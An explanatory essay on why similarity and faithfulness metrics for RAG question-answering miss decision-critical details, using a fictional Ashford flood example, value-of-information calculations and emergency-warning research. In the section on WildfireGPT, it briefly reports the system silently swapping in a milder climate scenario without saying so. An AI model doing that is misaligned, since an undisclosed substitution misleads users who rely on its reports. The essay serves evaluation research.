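# Why similarity and faithfulness metrics miss the details that decisions depend on in LLM answers

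## How answers are scored automatically, and a flood question to test the scores

A large language model (LLM) writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing text. Companies and public agencies use LLMs to answer questions in ordinary language, and developers judge the answers largely by automatic scores. The usual scores measure how closely an answer resembles an approved answer, how much of it the source documents support, or how well it fits the subject of the question. In *SCORE*, a study of questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores often fail to show whether an answer contains the details a decision needs. A detail is decision-critical if changing it to another plausible value would change the reader's best action. A deadline for leaving is one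 example, because the reader should act differently if it is six rather than eight, however it is worded.

Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most US emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but specialists think its use is probably widespread in state and local disaster departments. Around the time Hurricane Isaias made landfall in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where high winds might threaten the coast. The manager had wanted local people to pay attention to the risk in their own county, a detail that general forecasts lack.

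### Answering from documents

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of using an LLM as a source of facts. An LLM cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to retain facts that rarely appear in their training text. Both weaknesses apply to an evacuation order that a small town issued this afternoon.

The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and then has a language model answer from them. Mehta, Ojo and Curry, in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, divide RAG into three stages. In indexing, software stores a collection of documents, usually cut into short passages, in a searchable form. In retrieval, it picks out the passages that best match the user's question; these passages are the retrieved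 text. In generation, the language model receives the question and the retrieved text and writes an answer.

The system that Shomee and colleagues built draws on about 600,000 climate-related records. For each question, it retrieves the five abstracts closest in meaning and adds a profile of the person asking (profession, type of concern, location and time span). An LLM then uses all of this to write a short answer in points. Ask CAL FIRE, the chatbot of California's state fire agency, is a more familiar example of answering from documents. In *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, the California Governor's Office (2025) promised "near-real-time emergency information" from the chatbot, which uses what is already on the agency's website.

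A RAG answer can go wrong because the search returns the wrong passages or because the model mishandles the right ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a RAG system is harder to evaluate than a language model alone. It adds that an answer can be highly faithful to its documents and still be of little help, possibly because the search returned too little.

### Why software does the scoring

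A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right letter. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about disaster management, which are marked by exact match. It also has 1,000 open questions, which a system answers in its own words. Each open question has a reference answer, which people have written or checked, and the system's answer is compared with it. The reference answers average about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A system may give every fact in a reference answer but use few of the same phrases.

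People can judge such answers, but slowly. Chen and colleagues had annotators check the answers to only 200 of the 1,000 open questions. With 20 models to compare and an average of 4.4 required facts per question, one round of checking those 200 takes about 17,500 yes-or-no judgements. Shomee and colleagues collected human ratings for 50 of their 1,412 question-answer pairs. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $4 per biography to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and estimated that checking all 6,500 they wanted to examine would have cost $26,000.

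A two-line answer about a flood would take less work to check than a biography, but the developer has to check it many times. As Es and colleagues point out, a RAG system's performance depends on the retrieval model, the document collection, the language model and the wording of the prompt, so it needs a lot of tuning, and each adjustment requires another round of scoring. Without automation, developers would probably do very little testing. According to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), the agency's deputy chief of communications and a team of about four people tested Ask CAL FIRE before its launch with questions they expected from the public.

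Developers need automatic scores and will use them to choose between designs, so a bad score can lead them to choose the wrong one. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 69 cases in which an official US weather alert was active, using an LLM assistant that had no access to the alert. In one version, the prompt also told the assistant to say that it could not see alerts. A program that searched for set patterns of words flagged 21.7% of answers as wrongly implying calm without this instruction and 5.8% with it, which made the instruction look effective. When Fadurudeen read the answers and labelled them by hand, the rates were 37.7% without the instruction and 44.9% with it, a difference well within chance. Across all versions of the assistant, the program had missed 53 of the 57 answers that wrongly implied calm.

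This was a small pilot with one model and one rater, who had also built the assistant and who revised the labelling scheme after a first pass. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the program's results and the rater's. A developer who relied on the program would have adopted an instruction with no measurable benefit.

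### What the scores compare

Most scores do more than search for phrases. They use up to four texts: the question, the system's answer, the retrieved text and a reference answer. *ragR* (2026), a package in the R programming language for assessing RAG systems, stores all four for every test question. The types of score differ mainly in which of these texts they compare.

Similarity metrics compare an LLM's answer with a reference answer. Some count the words the two answers share, and others compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

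Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, so it needs no reference answer. A claim is a single statement that the checker extracts from the answer and tests separately. The checker tests claims rather than sentences because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues found such a mix in 40% of the sentences in their ChatGPT biographies, and a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been wrong about part of it.

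Relevance scores estimate how well the answer's subject matches the question's, regardless of the details the answer gives. Key-fact coverage is the share of required facts that the answer states. Chen and colleagues drew these facts from the reference answer. Specificity is how narrowly a claim identifies the place, time, amount or kind of thing it describes. Shomee and colleagues score it by checking, claim by claim, whether the answer gives a hazard, a location, a timeline and an intensity that the retrieved text supports.

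An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer, now does much of this checking. Es and colleagues use one to extract claims and decide whether the retrieved text supports each. Mehta and colleagues describe a trade-off between methods. Counting shared words takes little computation and the arithmetic is easy to follow, but it captures little of the meaning. An LLM judge captures more of the meaning but takes more computation, and its verdict depends on the model used and is hard to inspect.

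### The Ashford question

A small fictional case is enough to try all of these scores on. A river is rising, and a resident of the town of Ashford asks a RAG system who in Ashford must leave, by when, and how high the water will get. The system fetches two passages. Passage 1 is about Ashford:

> Dangerous flooding is expected in Ashford. Residents of Zone B must leave by 18:00 today. The river will reach 3 metres.

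Passage 2 is about Marlow, another town:

> In Marlow, residents of Zone D must leave by 21:00 today. The river will reach 2 metres.

The reference answer is "Residents of Zone B must leave by 18:00 today because water will reach 3 metres." Four systems used the same two passages to write the answers below.

| Answer | Text | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Residents of Zone B must leave by 20:00 today because water will reach 3 metres." | Altered detail |
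| B | "Residents must leave because water will reach dangerous levels." | Omitted detail |
| C | "Get out of Zone B before 6 pm: flooding of 3 m is forecast." | Right, in other words |
| D | "Residents of Zone D must leave by 21:00 today because water will reach 2 metres." | Misapplied detail |

Answer C is the best one because it gives the correct zone, deadline and water level. It shares little of the reference answer's wording and leaves out "today", but anyone asking about an order in force will assume it.

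Answer A contains an altered detail. It is the reference answer with 18:00 changed to 20:00, and its claims about the zone and the water are still true. A woman in Zone B who reads it at 16:00 may plan to leave at 19:00, thinking she has an hour to spare, when she should have left by 18:00. Nothing in the sentence would make her suspicious. The error must have arisen in generation, because the retrieved text gave the correct time.

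Min and colleagues found the same fault in PerplexityAI, a commercial system that answers using a search engine. They examined 30 statements that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and a third of these contradicted a number, date or name in a single sentence of Wikipedia. One gave 25 November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gave November 2020. This small sample from a 2023 product can't be used to estimate how often current systems make such errors, but it shows that a system can make them even with access to the right document.

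Answer B omits the zone, the hour and the height, all of which were in passage 1. Its advice is sound for the woman in Zone B, but she cannot tell from it whether the order covers her street or how long she has. Her neighbour in another zone may leave unnecessarily. FEMA, the US disaster agency, includes location, timeframe and magnitude among the things a warning message should state. People tend to search for such details when a warning leaves them out, and Sutton, Walpole and colleagues note in *Content Mapping* that this search can delay their response. Ask CAL FIRE had a similar gap in mid-2025, when it could not provide information about evacuation orders, which The Markup's headline called the "one crucial question".

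A misapplied detail is true of a different place or time from the one in the question. Every detail in answer D comes from passage 2 and is correct for Marlow. The woman in Zone B looks for her zone, finds only Zone D, and stays at home. If Ashford also has a Zone D, people there may leave unnecessarily. The retrieval stage contributed to the error by returning a passage about the wrong town, which the model then used to answer.

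A misapplied detail can come from the wrong time as well as the wrong place. When reporters asked Ask CAL FIRE whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, it gave the "latest" figure as 50%, as of 10 June. That figure was six days old, and containment had reached 85%. The Markup also reports that the chatbot answered none of the reporters' queries incorrectly, so they evidently did not count an outdated figure as incorrect, though someone deciding whether to return home probably would.

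D is misleading partly because it leaves out the name of the town. If it had begun "In Marlow", any reader in Ashford would have seen the mistake. Human-written messages can also give people information meant for another place without naming that place. On 9 January 2025 an evacuation warning intended for people near the Kenneth Fire went to nearly 10 million residents of Los Angeles County. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reproduces the text, which referred to a warning "in your area". Newsday reports that county officials had coded the alert for a smaller group of phones, but the location coding did not save in the federal alert channel. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) blamed vague wording as well as software failures. People miles from the fire could not tell from the message that the warning was meant for others.

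A score used to choose a system for Ashford has to rank C first. The order of the other three is open to argument. B may do less harm than A or D, because readers can see that something is missing from it, whereas A and D look complete, but B could also lead a whole town to evacuate. One example can show that a score can go wrong and why, but not how often it does so on real answers. Which scores rank C first, and what about the design of the others prevents them from doing so?

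## Which details a decision depends on

Answer C to the Ashford question left out "today" without harm, but one wrong number made answer A dangerous. Judging whether a metric scores both answers sensibly requires a rule for which details matter.

A detail is decision-critical for a reader if that reader's best action differs between at least two of its plausible values. The deadline qualifies for the woman in Zone B. The height of the water less clearly does, because she is under an order to leave and should obey it whether the river reaches 2 metres or 3. A shopkeeper whose flood barrier holds back a river of up to 2.5 metres needs the figure, because the barrier is enough at 2 metres but the stock has to go upstairs at 3.

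The definition needs the word "plausible" because almost any detail would change someone's plans if its value were strange enough, and an answer can't rule out every strange value.

### What a detail is worth

Decision analysis, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can put a number on a detail. The usual reference for the calculation is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), although *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces one version back to 1959. The value of learning a detail before choosing is:

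> E[max over actions of U] − max over actions of E[U]

U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the reader, and E is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. In the first term, the reader learns the detail and then picks the best action given that detail. In the second, the reader has to pick one action without knowing the detail.

Suppose a resident of Ashford has heard that one zone will flood, but not which, and puts the chance that it is hers at 0.1. If she leaves, she loses 1, in any unit. If she stays, she loses 20 if her zone floods and nothing if it stays dry. Without knowing the zone, she would lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average by staying, so she does better to leave and lose 1. If she learns the zone before deciding, she leaves only if it is hers, and her average loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The detail is therefore worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

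This is what answer B costs her, since nine times in ten she pays for a journey she did not need. The figure depends heavily on what she believed beforehand:

| Chance that her zone floods | Best action without the detail | Average cost without it | Average cost with it | Value of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Stay | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | Either | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
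| 0.1 | Leave | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Leave | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The detail is worth most when the probability of a flood is 0.05, where she has no reason to prefer either action. Below that she would otherwise stay, so the detail can get her out before a flood, and above it she would otherwise leave, so the detail can save her a needless trip. At 0 and 1 the detail is worth 0 because she already knows it. A detail is also worth 0 if the same action is best whatever the detail turns out to be, because the two terms of the formula are then equal. For example, the river's exact height is worth 0 to the woman under orders to leave, as long as her only decision is whether to leave.

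Two details can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose Ashford has ten zones, each equally likely to be the one that floods, and a visitor does not know which zone the hotel is in. Learning only that Zone B will flood leaves the hotel's chance of flooding at 0.1, so it is worth nothing, and so is learning only that the hotel is in Zone B. Learning both is worth 0.9. A checker that tests whether each detail alone would change the visitor's action would discard both.

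The value can be measured as the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility (as in the formula above) or the most that the reader should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against the utility version where attitudes to risk are important. A 0.9 from the Ashford decision and a 0.9 from a bridge engineer's decision may not be comparable, so averaging such figures over a thousand test questions would be hard to defend. The definition of a decision-critical detail avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the value is above zero.

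### Quality and value

Weather forecasters faced the same problem long before LLMs. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is how well it matches what happens. Value is the benefit users get from it when they make decisions.

Murphy reports that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may not even rise steadily with quality unless one respects the many aspects of quality. The shopkeeper's barrier shows how this can happen. Say the river peaks at 2.6 metres. A forecast of 2.4 metres is off by only 0.2, but the shopkeeper trusts the barrier and loses the stock. A forecast of 3.5 metres is off by 0.9, but the shopkeeper moves everything upstairs in time. Ranking two forecasts by their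 average error can therefore put them in the wrong order for a particular user. This doesn't justify exaggerating, because the higher forecast would have wasted an afternoon's work on a day when the river peaked at 2.3 metres.

Similarity and faithfulness metrics measure how well one thing matches another, as does Murphy's "quality", which Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarise as a match between forecasts and observations. But these metrics are a step further from value than a forecaster's measure is, because they compare an answer with a text, which may itself be wrong about the flood, out of date, or about Marlow. Answer A is very close to the reference answer, just as 2.4 metres is very close to 2.6, and in both cases the small difference crosses the threshold at which the best action changes.

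A detail's value also depends on the user's circumstances. *Predictability past predictability present* points out that a forecast's value depends partly on whether the user can act to reduce the harm. For example, an accurate evacuation deadline doesn't help someone whose only road out is already flooded.

### What warnings have to contain

Nobody can work out the value of every detail for every resident, so people who write warnings use lists. The best known comes from a 1990 review by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, two social scientists who studied how the public responds to warnings. As *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) restates it, a warning should include:

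- the hazard and its consequences
- what people should do
- the place and the people at risk
- the time by which people should start acting, and the time by which they should have finished
- who is sending the message

*The Warning Lexicon* turned this list into ready-made sentences. It broke down 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas and, after specialists checked the results, produced statements for 48 hazards and 112 protective actions. One of the original messages was "Portland Fire reports large wildfire in NW Portland. Evacuate the area immediately." It includes a source, a hazard, a location, an instruction and a time, but omits the fire's impacts.

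Even the Ashford reference answer falls short of this standard. It includes the zone, the instruction, the deadline and the height of the water, but omits the name of the town and who issued the order, so a system could match it perfectly and still write a poor warning.

The value-of-information formula assumes that the reader understands and believes what the answer states. Real readers often don't, so the list includes some items that look surprising next to the formula. Under the formula, someone who will obey the order gains nothing from learning that it came from the county sheriff. But the source affects how likely a reader thinks the order is to be real, and if she puts that chance too low, she stays at home. The hazard description may work in the same way, by making it clear why leaving makes sense.

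The experimental evidence broadly favours complete messages. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a standardised message built from the lexicon understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act than people who read the kinds of message agencies now send. This held even when the agency's message was complete, so wording and layout must matter as well as contents. In the *Content Mapping* experiment, Sutton and colleagues removed one of the five contents at a time from a complete message about a wildfire or a chemical release. The effects differed by content and by hazard, as one would expect from the definition, so a fixed list that weights all five equally for every hazard is only an approximation.

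These studies measure what people say about a message, and much less is known about what they then do. *The Warning Lexicon* explains that hypothetical scenarios lack the sights and neighbours that influence a real decision, and that people overestimate their willingness to act when nothing is at stake. The list is good evidence about what readers need to understand and believe a warning, but weaker evidence about how many more of them leave in time when a warning includes those details.

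Official messages often omit some of the five contents. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022. Only 8.5% had all five contents, and the source and the time were missing much more often than the rest. Lack of space explains some of this, as alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019 and the newer 360-character ones are more often complete. But *Ember Alerts*, a study of 1,284 wildfire alerts from January 2020 to April 2022, also found that authorities included timing less often than location or guidance. Emergency managers seem to want this detail themselves. In a student paper from the University of Oklahoma, Jolley found that they were most interested in the location and timing of a possible wildfire and the weather that would affect it.

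The best document a RAG system can find may be an alert that gives no deadline. An answer that reproduces the alert faithfully will also lack a deadline, because the authority that wrote the alert left it out.

A list of critical details can also leave out one that a decision depends on. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* includes a sample wildfire message that tells people to take Highway 15 south and avoid Mountain Road, which fire has blocked. People need the route to leave safely, but it is not one of the four details (hazard, location, timeline and intensity) that Shomee and colleagues score.

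### The alerting standard

Computers that pass warnings between agencies, phones and sirens need a more formal list. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2* (2010) is the usual one. OASIS, a standards body, describes it as a template for effective warnings that draws on academic research and practical experience. An alert in this format can hold one or more blocks of information about an event, and the standard fixes which fields each block must have:

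| Field | Status | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Required | How soon to act: immediately, within the next hour, in the near future, no longer, or unknown |
| Severity | Required | The threat to life or property, from minor to extreme, or unknown |
| Certainty | Required | Observed, likely (above about 50%), possible (up to about 50%), unlikely, or unknown |
| Onset | Optional | When the event should begin |
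| Expiry | Optional | When the information lapses |
| Area | Optional | A description in words, with a polygon, circle or code if available |
| Instruction | Optional | What recipients should do |

So an alert can meet the standard by filling in the required fields and still leave out details its readers need, such as where the flood is, when it will start and what to do about it. If the sender gives no expiry time, OASIS lets each recipient decide when the message stops applying. This flexibility makes sense because a sender may not know when a chemical leak began, and rejecting incomplete alerts would delay some urgent ones.

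The certainty field is also too coarse for some decisions. In the worked example, the resident should leave if the chance of a flood in her zone is above 5%. "Possible" covers both a 3% chance and a 40% chance, so she can't use it to decide whether to leave.

### Thresholds in infrastructure

In many engineering decisions, a number matters only because it falls above or below a threshold. For example, the National Electrical Safety Code, the main US safety standard for overhead power lines, requires designers in its "heavy" loading district to allow for half an inch of ice all around the wire, together with a wind of about 40 miles per hour. In the "medium" district, the ice allowance is a quarter of an inch. On a wire one inch thick, the half-inch coat weighs 2.4 times as much as the quarter-inch one, because each added layer has a larger circumference.

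An operator whose lines are built for half an inch of ice may do nothing about a forecast of 0.3 or 0.4 inches, but at 0.7 inches it would make sense to call in repair crews. An answer of "significant icing" would be true in all three cases, so it wouldn't help the operator decide. Because lines have safety margins, half an inch shouldn't bring wires down, but it is a reasonable point to start preparing. For lines built to the medium standard, 0.3 inches would already exceed what they were designed for. As in the hotel example, the operator needs both facts, the forecast and the design standard, before either is useful.

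The design of a culvert, a pipe or channel that carries a stream under a road, depends on the return period of the flood it must handle. A 50-year flood has a 2% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. US federal regulations make this the minimum design flood for the through lanes of Interstate highways that cross floodplains, and set no minimum for other highways. The name misleads many people. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance of at least one 100-year flood over the same period is about 39%.

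An engineer can't choose a culvert size from "the site may experience heavy flooding." The engineer needs the peak flow for the return period that the road's owner has chosen, but only precisely enough to pick between one standard pipe size and the next. A maintenance crew at the same culvert during a storm needs the depth of water on the road, not the return period. The US National Weather Service warns that about 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars and that 2 feet can carry away SUVs and trucks.

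### Asking the reader first

All these cases assume that the system has information about who is asking and why. *A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes WildfireGPT, a system later published under the name MARSHA, which collects this information from the user. It begins with set questions about the user's profession, main concern, location and time horizon, and about which aspects of wildfire risk the user wants to explore. It then writes a profile, has the user confirm it, and proposes a plan, which the user can change. It looks up fire records, climate projections, census data and research papers only after these steps.

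Xie and colleagues tested what the profile contributes by giving the system the same request with different amounts of information about the user. The request was for recommendations to make a forest more resilient to wildfire. Without a profile, the system suggested thinning trees, using drones, cooperating internationally and reducing carbon footprints. With a location and a timeline, it mentioned native species and selective cutting. When the profile described the manager of a power grid, it recommended sensors along the grid and a wider cleared strip around transmission lines.

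The last set of recommendations clearly suits the reader better, but the advice to widen the cleared strip beyond the regulations, as Xie and colleagues quote it, does not specify how many feet to add, so a grid manager could not use it to send out a crew. The reader's profession indicates which kinds of detail to look for, but the system still has to find their values.

Xie and colleagues evaluated the system in ten case studies with specialists from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre where several of the team also work. In one-hour interviews, the specialists either asked questions from their own projects or played a local user, such as a homeowner near Covington, Virginia, or an urban planner in Beaverton, Oregon. The specialists rated each response on ten questions, with 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "could be better" and 0 for "no".

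Responses scored 97.8% for relevance to the user's location, 98.6% for the timeline and 100% for the user's concern. They scored 92.9% on whether the analysis followed from the data and literature, and 92.6% on whether they explained enough. Urban planners and homeowners often wanted more detail, while climate scientists wanted less. The Beaverton case scored only 2.5 out of 5 for explanation.

Scores so close to the maximum are hard to interpret. The raters were colleagues of some of the system's builders, they rated no rival system in the interviews, and none of the ten questions covered whether a response contained the figure the user needed to decide. In the case study on Las Vegas, New Mexico, the system recommended erosion control and better filtration to protect the town's water from sediment after a fire. The specialist called this highly relevant and added that their own team had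 been trying to predict the sediment load to design such measures, but the printed extract from the response does not give a sediment load.

A separate comparison was better at catching this sort of failure. Xie and colleagues took ten data requests from the case studies and checked whether each system's data were for the right place. WildfireGPT supplied data for nine of them, always for the right place. ChatClimate, a chatbot built on the reports of the UN's climate panel, never supplied data for the right place, and answered a question about fire danger in Boston partly with trends in the Arctic and the western US. WildfireGPT made its one error in data accuracy in the Denver case, where it was asked for a high-emissions climate scenario but used a milder one, the only one it had, without mentioning the substitution. The specialist gave the Denver case perfect relevance ratings on all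 six questions. The comparison reran requests outside the interviews, so the specialist may not have rated that exact response, but a question about relevance would have been unlikely to expose the problem anyway.

### Hard cases for the definition

People reading the same answer may have different decisions to make. The woman in Zone B needs the deadline, and the shopkeeper needs the height of the river. Even when readers face the same choice, they may need different details. Suppose that moving patients out of a hospital in Ashford would cost 25, more than the 20 it would lose in a flood. The hospital should stay put whether or not a flood is coming, so knowing its zone doesn't help with that choice, though it may well be critical for deciding whether to move the generators upstairs. Whether a detail is decision-critical therefore depends on the reader and the decision, and anyone designing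 a score needs to specify whose decision it covers. They can name a single reader in each test question, or list the details that any likely reader would need and accept longer answers. The alerting standard is a compromise, under which senders should use separate blocks when different recipients need different instructions. Its users are still finding new readers to provide for. In November 2026 OASIS scheduled training on an extension that adds occupancy information, which residents hardly need but which helps emergency services decide where to send their resources.

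A detail can also be critical when nobody knows it yet. Suppose the council has not decided which zone to evacuate and will announce it at 15:00. At noon, no honest answer can name the zone, but an answer can give the time of the announcement. If leaving after 15:00 means a loss of 3 because of the traffic, the resident's expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if she waits, against 1 if she leaves at once, so knowing the announcement time is worth 0.7 to her. If the loss from leaving late were 10 or more, she would gain nothing by waiting. Millner and Heyen (2017) make a similar argument about an organisation that has to position its resources before a hurricane. The value of predicting the storm's path depends on how forecasts improve as the storm approaches and on the cost of repeatedly changing plans.

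Sometimes the detail may exist but the system has no record of it. When Xie and colleagues asked for 150 years of fire history around Naperville, Illinois, none of the three systems they compared could supply it. WildfireGPT said so and offered recent fire records and projections in its place. ChatClimate wrote about broad climate trends. Perplexity AI acknowledged the gap and then described the history of the Naperville Fire Department. A key-fact list that demanded the fire history would give all three the same mark of zero, although only the first response gave the user something to work with. (Supplying an invented figure would be worse than any of them, for reasons that belong with the cases where a more specific answer does more harm.)

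The definition helps least when the question doesn't point to a decision. "Is Ashford at risk of flooding?" might come from a resident ready to evacuate, someone buying a house or a pupil doing homework. The resident needs a deadline for leaving, the buyer needs a return period, and the pupil may need neither. Many test questions also don't point to a decision. For *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports*, Kuai, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,776 questions from reports on past disasters, and the largest group covers what happened, when, where and how strongly. A warning needs the same kinds of detail, but a question about the magnitude of an earthquake years ago doesn't help anyone make a decision. Such a test can show whether a system gets its facts right, but not whether it would pick out the facts that someone needs.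 To test that, the question has to include a decision, or the system has to be free to ask for one.

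## Similarity to a reference answer

When a test question comes with a decision and a reference answer that contains every detail the decision requires, the easiest way to use the reference is to measure how closely a system's answer resembles it. But the best-known measure of this kind ranks the right answer to the Ashford question last.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for judging automatic summaries. As Nair, Rao and Shankarmani (2024), in *Assessment of Transformer-Based Encoder-Decoder Model for Human-Like Summarization*, explain, ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a text shares with its reference, and ROUGE-L uses the longest subsequence they share. A subsequence keeps the words in order but may skip some. Either count gives three scores:

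> precision = shared words / words in the answer
>
> recall = shared words / words in the reference answer
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the answer contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the answer lacks words that the reference contains. F1 is high only if both are high. The Ashford reference answer, "Residents of Zone B must leave by 18:00 today because water will reach 3 metres", has 15 words if "18:00" counts as one. ROUGE-1 ranks the four answers like this:

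| Answer | Words | Shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong hour) | 15 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| D (Marlow's details) | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B (no details) | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| C (right, in other words) | 14 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Answer C shares only "of", "Zone", "B" and "3" with the reference. It gets no credit for "6 pm", which means the same as "18:00", or for "m" in place of "metres". The woman in Zone B would stay at home if she followed Answer D, yet it scores almost three times as high as Answer C. ROUGE-L gives the same four F1 scores, because the shared words in each answer are in the same order as in the reference.

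Some programs split "18:00" into "18" and "00". The reference then has 16 words, and answer A matches 15 of them, because the minutes are right. Its score goes up slightly, to 0.94.

### Comparing vectors

One remedy is to compare meanings instead of spellings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that usually mean nothing individually. Training adjusts the network until texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so "leave" and "get out" should have similar embeddings.

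A list of numbers can also be read as a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

> cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

For instance, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows in the same direction score 1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, mostly between 768 and 4,096 in Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*.

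A developer can embed the whole answer and the whole reference and take the cosine of the two vectors. BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper, works at a finer scale. It gives every word (or piece of a word) its own vector, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. If the reference has word vectors r₁ to rₘ and the answer has a₁ to aₙ, then:

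> recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)
>
> precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

Recall matches each word in the reference to its best match in the answer, and precision does the same from the answer to the reference. F1 combines the two as before. Answer C should score much higher here than under ROUGE, since "before" can match "by" and "flooding" can match "water".

The training that brings "before" close to "by" also brings "18:00" close to "20:00", because both times appear in timetables, opening hours and evacuation orders, surrounded by much the same words. The same happens with the letters of two evacuation zones and with many opposites, such as "rise" and "fall".

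### The dilution argument

The case against these scores for decision-critical details has three premises:

- The score is an average over all the words.
- A decision-critical detail takes up only one or two of those words.
- A changed number has a vector similar to the original's, with a cosine of s.

Changing one word out of n lowers that word's contribution to the average from 1 to s, so the score drops by about (1 − s)/n. If s were 0.8, for example, answer A would lose 0.2/15, or about 0.013, for an error that could leave someone in the flood zone two hours after the deadline.

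Whether 0.013 is a small penalty depends on what else changes the score. C would overtake A only if its words matched those in the reference answer with an average cosine above 0.987, which is hard for a sentence in different words. Nair and colleagues trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and compared its summaries with reference summaries. Over ten rounds of training, the average BERTScore F1 stayed between 0.899 and 0.908, so fluent summaries fell short of a perfect score by about seven times as much as answer A would. Some of that shortfall must come from differences in content, but a 0.013 penalty would be hard to notice among differences of that size.

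ROUGE-1 and basic BERTScore average over words by definition. BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. If the hour counted five times as much as each other word, A would lose 5/19 of 0.2, or 0.053, which is a real improvement. But important words are not always rare. The word "not" is among the most common in English and can reverse an evacuation order, so this option would make a missing "not" count for even less.

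Sentence embedding models combine the whole sentence into one vector rather than simply averaging its words, so the hour could, in principle, strongly influence the result. Deng and colleagues tested whether numbers do. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, each with two answers that differed only in the number (220 and 180, say). A model passed a question if the question's vector was closer to the right answer's vector than to the wrong one's. The 13 models averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers and 50.0% for four-digit ones. The best result for any model in any format was 74.2%, on one-digit decimals such as 0.8.

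That task is harder than noticing a changed number, because the model also has to connect "above 200" with 220. A second experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer to the Ashford case. They embedded 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder, identical except for a number that ran from 1 to 1,000, and compared each copy with the next. Nearly all the cosine similarities were close to 1, much closer than when they embedded the numbers alone. The shared words evidently determined most of the embedding. The experiment covered only one model, and a change from 437 to 438 is small, but a change from 18 to 20 is also small and still matters to a reader with a deadline.

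The premise about one or two words fits answer A. Answer D changes three words, so its score would drop by about 0.04, and answer B leaves out so many words that the argument doesn't apply to it. The effect is worse in a longer answer: one changed word in a 100-word answer would lower the score by 0.002.

The premise about similar vectors matters least. ROUGE gives a changed number no credit, which is equivalent to setting s to 0, and A still loses only 1/15, or about 0.07. Even a perfect number detector would therefore have little effect on a score that still averaged over every word.

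The formula also leaves out context. The models behind BERTScore give each word a vector that depends on its neighbours, so changing the hour also slightly shifts the vectors of "leave", "by" and "today". If the other 14 words each dropped to a cosine of 0.99, A would lose (0.2 + 0.14)/15, or 0.023, instead of 0.013. Context can also reduce the loss, because the two hours sit in otherwise identical sentences, which should make their vectors more alike and raise s. The size of each effect depends on the model, so (1 − s)/n is a rough guide.

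### Tests on altered answers

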